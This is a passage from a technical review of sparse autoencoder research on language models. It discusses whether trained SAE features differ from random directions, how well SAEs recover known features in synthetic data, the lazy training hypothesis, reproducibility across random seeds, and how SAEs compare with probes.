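All these experiments look at what happens after a direction. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features* looks at the computation before it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly a behaviour constrains a network's weights. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings that raise a loss by less than $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks as

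$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. In a simple bowl-shaped minimum, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss, so a higher value suggests that the behaviour depends on more of the network.

In the most successful version of the test, the loss measures how much a direction's activation, after a threshold, changes when the model's weights change. The study compared 500 SAE decoder vectors with 500 random directions in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The SAE features had higher coefficients on average, and a single cut-off separated the vast majority of them from the random directions. A version based on the model's output separated the two groups much less well.

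Only one simpler test did as well. On the 16 inputs where a direction was most active, it replaced the direction's activation with its average value and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and changed outputs. Averaging the effect over all inputs separated SAE features from random directions less clearly. This could partly explain the weak results in the other GPT-2 experiments, which pushed along latents that were inactive in the text.

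Commenters on *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features* questioned both its control and its theory. The study chose random directions without accounting for the uneven covariance of activations, a weakness it shares with Lindsey's and Gurnee's studies. One commenter asked whether an average of several SAE features would look different from a single feature. If not, SAE features might just lie in an interesting part of the space, with no individual direction being special.

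Another saw no obvious reason for random directions to have lower coefficients. A random direction overlaps with many features, so keeping its activation unchanged could require preserving more of the computation. Features for single input tokens should have low coefficients because they need hardly any computation. The test separates the two groups, but without an explanation of why, a high coefficient is weak evidence that a direction is a feature.

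### Single features and their mixtures

The question about averages has a partial answer in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), a follow-up to the contrastive experiments. They pushed activations along pairs of directions and along mixtures of the two, and recorded how large a push it took to change later activations by a set amount. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the parts of a push along each direction, as fractions of what that direction would need alone. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

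$$r_1^{\,p} + r_2^{\,p} = 1$$

If $p = 2$, the model is as sensitive to mixtures as to the original directions. If $p$ is higher, it is less sensitive to mixtures, as error correction would predict. When the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an even mixture of them needs a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large to have the same effect. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average exponents for layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B.

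| Directions | Average $p$ | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| Optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between real activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | Under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | Under 1% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | Under 1% |

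SAE latents did better than every control, including differences between real activations. Unequal variance probably doesn't explain this, because the principal components are the directions of highest variance and their exponent was close to 2. The result is better evidence than a large effect alone that the model responds differently to SAE directions than to other directions.

The result is consistent with the earlier finding that SAE features needed pushes about as large as random directions did, because the exponent compares each direction with its own mixtures and so does not depend on how strong the effect is. The advantage is small, at about 4%, and comes from the 33 most active latents of one SAE. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think imperfect alignment with the true features may lower the exponent. In a small artificial network with known features, true feature directions had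 exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. But their preliminary attempts to find features by maximising the exponent also produced directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

The experiments show that SAE training finds directions that affect the model's output more than uniformly random ones do, but much of that effect could come from matching the covariance of the activations. The mixture test suggests that SAEs also find something more specific. Running the test on SAEs with frozen or soft-frozen decoders would show whether this depends on learning the decoder directions.

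## What does training an SAE add to its random starting point?

Training usually moves an SAE's decoder vectors far enough from their random starting directions that many of them also appear in SAEs trained from a different start. It is harder to tell whether the new directions are the model's own features, because nobody has a list of those features. Researchers have therefore trained SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose, and compared SAEs that differ only in their random start.

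### Recovering known features

In their experiment with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. But only TopK SAEs recovered the features when all were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the second setting, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. The rarest features in this setting were active in about 3 samples per million, and the most common in about 6 per hundred.

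Even the low figures are evidence of learning, because an untrained SAE would have recovered none of the features. The chance that any vector in a random dictionary of this size has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the features is less than one in a trillion.

TopK's success also shows that the task was possible with this data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its hard limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions. This can only be part of the explanation, because the number of active features varied from sample to sample, typically between about 15 and 25. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK allows such variation, so one might have expected it to do better.

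### Why good reconstruction is not enough

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features, as the earlier calculation for random dictionaries showed. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.34 with any given vector, so greedily choosing the best direction 20 times could explain about 90% of the variance. An SAE selects directions less well than that, but it could still explain 67% with a dictionary that contains none of the features.

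The true features could explain 100% of the variance, since these artificial data contain no noise. For a real model, nobody knows how much the correct dictionary would explain, so we can't tell from an explained variance of 0.85 how much the SAE has missed.

Rare features are also easy to miss because they hardly affect the loss. In the second setting, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that ignored the other 57% would reconstruct activations almost as well.

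Training for sparsity can even lead an SAE to learn the wrong features. Suppose a model has features for dogs and golden retrievers with perpendicular directions, and both are active when a text mentions a golden retriever. An SAE with the true features needs two active latents for such a text. It could instead use one latent for other dogs and one for golden retrievers that writes both directions, which researchers call feature absorption. This gives the same perfect reconstruction with only one active latent, but the second latent has a cosine of just 0.71 with the golden retriever feature.

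Theory gives no general guarantee either. Korznikov and colleagues cite classical results showing that sparse dictionary learning is computationally hard in the worst case and that weak assumptions about the data do not ensure a unique solution. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that only one set of features minimises the loss and that training finds it. The BatchTopK result suggests that at least one of these assumptions can fail even on simple data.

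### Related features in SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data that is more like language. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of which tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a real model presumably has more features than an SAE has latents.

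They scored each latent by its F1 as a detector for the true feature it matched best. No design came close to a perfect score, and the best, Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88. Matryoshka SAEs also had the decoder vectors closest to the true directions, although their reconstruction was poor.

Matching-pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both measures of feature quality. They choose latents one at a time, much like the greedy method for random dictionaries. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. This would be expected from the geometry of random vectors, because accidental overlaps are larger in fewer dimensions and a greedy encoder can exploit them.

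The table gives Korznikov and colleagues' results on the same benchmark with 20 active latents instead of 100. Similarity is again the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent.

| SAE design | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

A random dictionary in 768 dimensions would score roughly 0.12 to 0.16, depending on its size. Every design scored higher, so each learned something about the features, but the lowest score is only about twice what a random dictionary would get.

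Matryoshka SAEs come last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two papers measure similarity differently, and Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their smaller experiment. Recovery seems to depend heavily on such choices, so ranking the designs from either result would be premature.

An imperfect trained dictionary can still be a useful starting point. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used one to initialize a slower method that alternates between finding the best sparse code for each sample and improving the dictionary. With a TopK SAE's decoder, the recovery score started at 0.87 and rose to 0.94 within 5 rounds. With a random dictionary, it started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Both starting points eventually gave the same result, so in this small artificial problem, SAE training saved time but did not improve the final dictionary.

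### The lazy training hypothesis

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues found that reconstruction improved long before the decoder vectors had moved far. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions. The paper gives two figures for the cosine similarity to those directions after 10% of training, about 0.8 in the text and about 1.0 in a caption.

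They suggest that SAEs may be in a "lazy training" regime, a term from neural network theory for training that greatly reduces the loss while barely changing the parameters. They designed the soft-frozen decoder to test this hypothesis, and its good scores are their main evidence.

Korznikov and colleagues show the cosines between decoder vectors and their starting directions only after 5% and 10% of training. The simplest test of the lazy description would be to measure them again at the end. A decoder vector that starts with a cosine of 0.1 to a feature, about the highest expected by chance, must turn at least 47 degrees to reach 0.8, so its cosine with its starting direction falls to 0.68 or less. If nearly all the final cosines were above 0.68, the SAE could have recovered hardly any features individually. If most were far below 0.68, the lazy description would be wrong for the finished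 SAE, though it might still fit early training.

Another test is to see how much the scores depend on small turns. Korznikov and colleagues varied the limit on the soft-frozen decoder, using BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 0.562 |
| 18° | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 26° | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 37° | 0.785 | 0.728 |
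| Unlimited | 0.852 | 0.720 |

The first 18 degrees of turning account for 62% of the improvement in explained variance from a frozen decoder to an unrestricted one. This supports a weak version of the hypothesis, that small turns are enough for most of the benefit, but contradicts a stronger version, that the turns hardly matter.

The vectors also appear to keep moving after reconstruction has nearly levelled off. Ghosh and colleagues compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 500 million tokens with others trained on less data. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of its counterpart.

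| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder point to the same counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations only slightly worse than the one trained on 500 million, but the average cosine similarity between their matched decoder vectors was 0.45. This suggests that good reconstruction doesn't depend on finding a particular set of directions.

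The agreement on counterparts in the first column may partly reflect a shared random starting point. In two of the paper's three example pairs, all from ReLU SAEs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started with the same vectors. In one of these pairs, the latent responds to the word "average" after 5 million tokens, while its counterpart responds to mathematical formatting. If the SAEs did start with the same vectors, the low cosines also mean that many vectors changed direction considerably between the short and the long training run, contrary to the lazy hypothesis.

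### Same data, different random start

Comparing SAEs with different random starts is a cleaner test, because whatever they have in common must come from training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights.

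The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

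By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. These shares are far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random vectors to a given latent in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it. But more than half of the latents in each SAE had no close counterpart in the other.

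With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some latents must recur much more reliably than others.

Many of the latents without a counterpart were interpretable. The average auto-interpretability score across all latents was 0.72. Latents that recurred in more SAEs tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also had high scores. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. Its nearest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters embedded in longer words.

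Overlap between seeds fell with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attributed the differences between seeds to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima, so training can settle in a different one from each starting point. In the conference version of their paper (2026), they describe SAE features as a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

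The design of the SAE matters too. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared several designs on GPT-2 by how often their latents reappeared:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of other SAEs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
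| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible but had the worst reconstruction. TopK SAEs remained partly unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens, with about 8% of latents almost never reappearing. But TopK SAEs recovered known features best in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, so the most reproducible design is not necessarily the most accurate.

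### Measuring agreement against random dictionaries

Researchers often measure agreement between two SAEs by mean maximum cosine similarity, which is the highest cosine between each decoder vector in one SAE and any decoder vector in the other, averaged over all latents. Two random dictionaries score above zero because each vector will have some near neighbour in the other dictionary by chance. This baseline is higher when there are fewer dimensions.

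In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the random baseline mathematically, and it matched simulated values to within 0.03%. Liu then trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer for modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the agreement between seeds was still indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. The agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the baseline.

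The baseline here is therefore about 0.30, a score that someone who didn't know the baseline might mistake for partial agreement. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, where the activations have 1,024 dimensions, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times its baseline after enough training, for dictionaries of very different sizes.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found the same gap when training was short and used a stored set of activations. Reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in the latents' firing patterns and effects increased more slowly.

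These results fit the lazy hypothesis for short training runs but count against it for long ones. They also suggest that if an experimenter stops training when the loss flattens, the SAE's directions may agree with those from another seed no better than random directions would.

Agreement can exceed the baseline without reflecting anything the SAEs have learned about the data. Liu found that restarting inactive latents, a common training trick, briefly raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10. Agreement then fell below the level of SAEs trained without the trick, so the early peak came from the training procedure.

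Decoder vectors also don't capture when a latent fires, which is half of what defines it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can write the same direction without ever firing together, or fire identically while writing perpendicular directions, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, one latent might write a "dog" direction only in questions and another only in statements.

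Using both vectors seems to work well. Li used only the cosines of the encoder and decoder vectors to predict whether removing a latent and removing its match would have similar effects on a vision model's output. The prediction was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in the initial tests. This supports Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching rule, although their experiments were on language models.

### Seed-dependent does not mean random

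The seed results show that one SAE does not give a complete list of a model's features. If an SAE has no latent for deception, for instance, another SAE trained on the same data might have one. A latent found from only one seed may still be meaningful, because several different decompositions may describe the same activations equally well.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* demonstrates one way this could happen, using artificial activations in 32 dimensions made from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in the same plane. The 80 features reappeared in nearly every SAE, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Because a plane has only two dimensions, many different small sets of vectors can describe the 20 directions, and each random start can lead to a different set. The features are real, but the data do not determine which latents should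 represent them.

Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from different seeds spanned closely matching parts of the activation space. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each part has an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. The artificial example shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for most unstable latents.

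Unstable latents seem to matter less on average. In GPT-2 they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Removing them harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when the experimenters removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Their descriptions were also more often about the surface of the text, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents.

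Reproducibility also doesn't prove that a latent is one of the model's features. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but most of them are no easier to interpret than neurons. SAEs can also learn the same mistake from different seeds if the loss favours it, as in the golden retriever example. Agreement between seeds shows that a direction depends on the activations and not just on the random start, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

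Two SAEs can also have similar latents just because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, shared a seed. They think this probably helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers. If so, the trained vectors kept some trace of their random start, as the lazy hypothesis predicts.

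### Is the training worth its cost?

For detecting a concept that people can already label, a simple probe is usually the better choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) as finding that SAEs on language models do worse than logistic regression, and they found the same gap in their own test on artificial data. Logistic-regression probes trained directly on the activations averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs did not extract all of it. The comparison is uneven because the probes need labelled examples of every feature. SAEs need no labels, so they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

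The amount of training needed depends on the purpose. Ghosh and colleagues found that probing accuracy with one latent was broadly similar after 5 million and 500 million tokens, and that causal-editing scores did not consistently improve with more data. But the number of latents that closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE kept growing as training continued. A short run may be enough to get good reconstruction or probing scores, but making claims about individual latents requires a longer run and at least one more seed.
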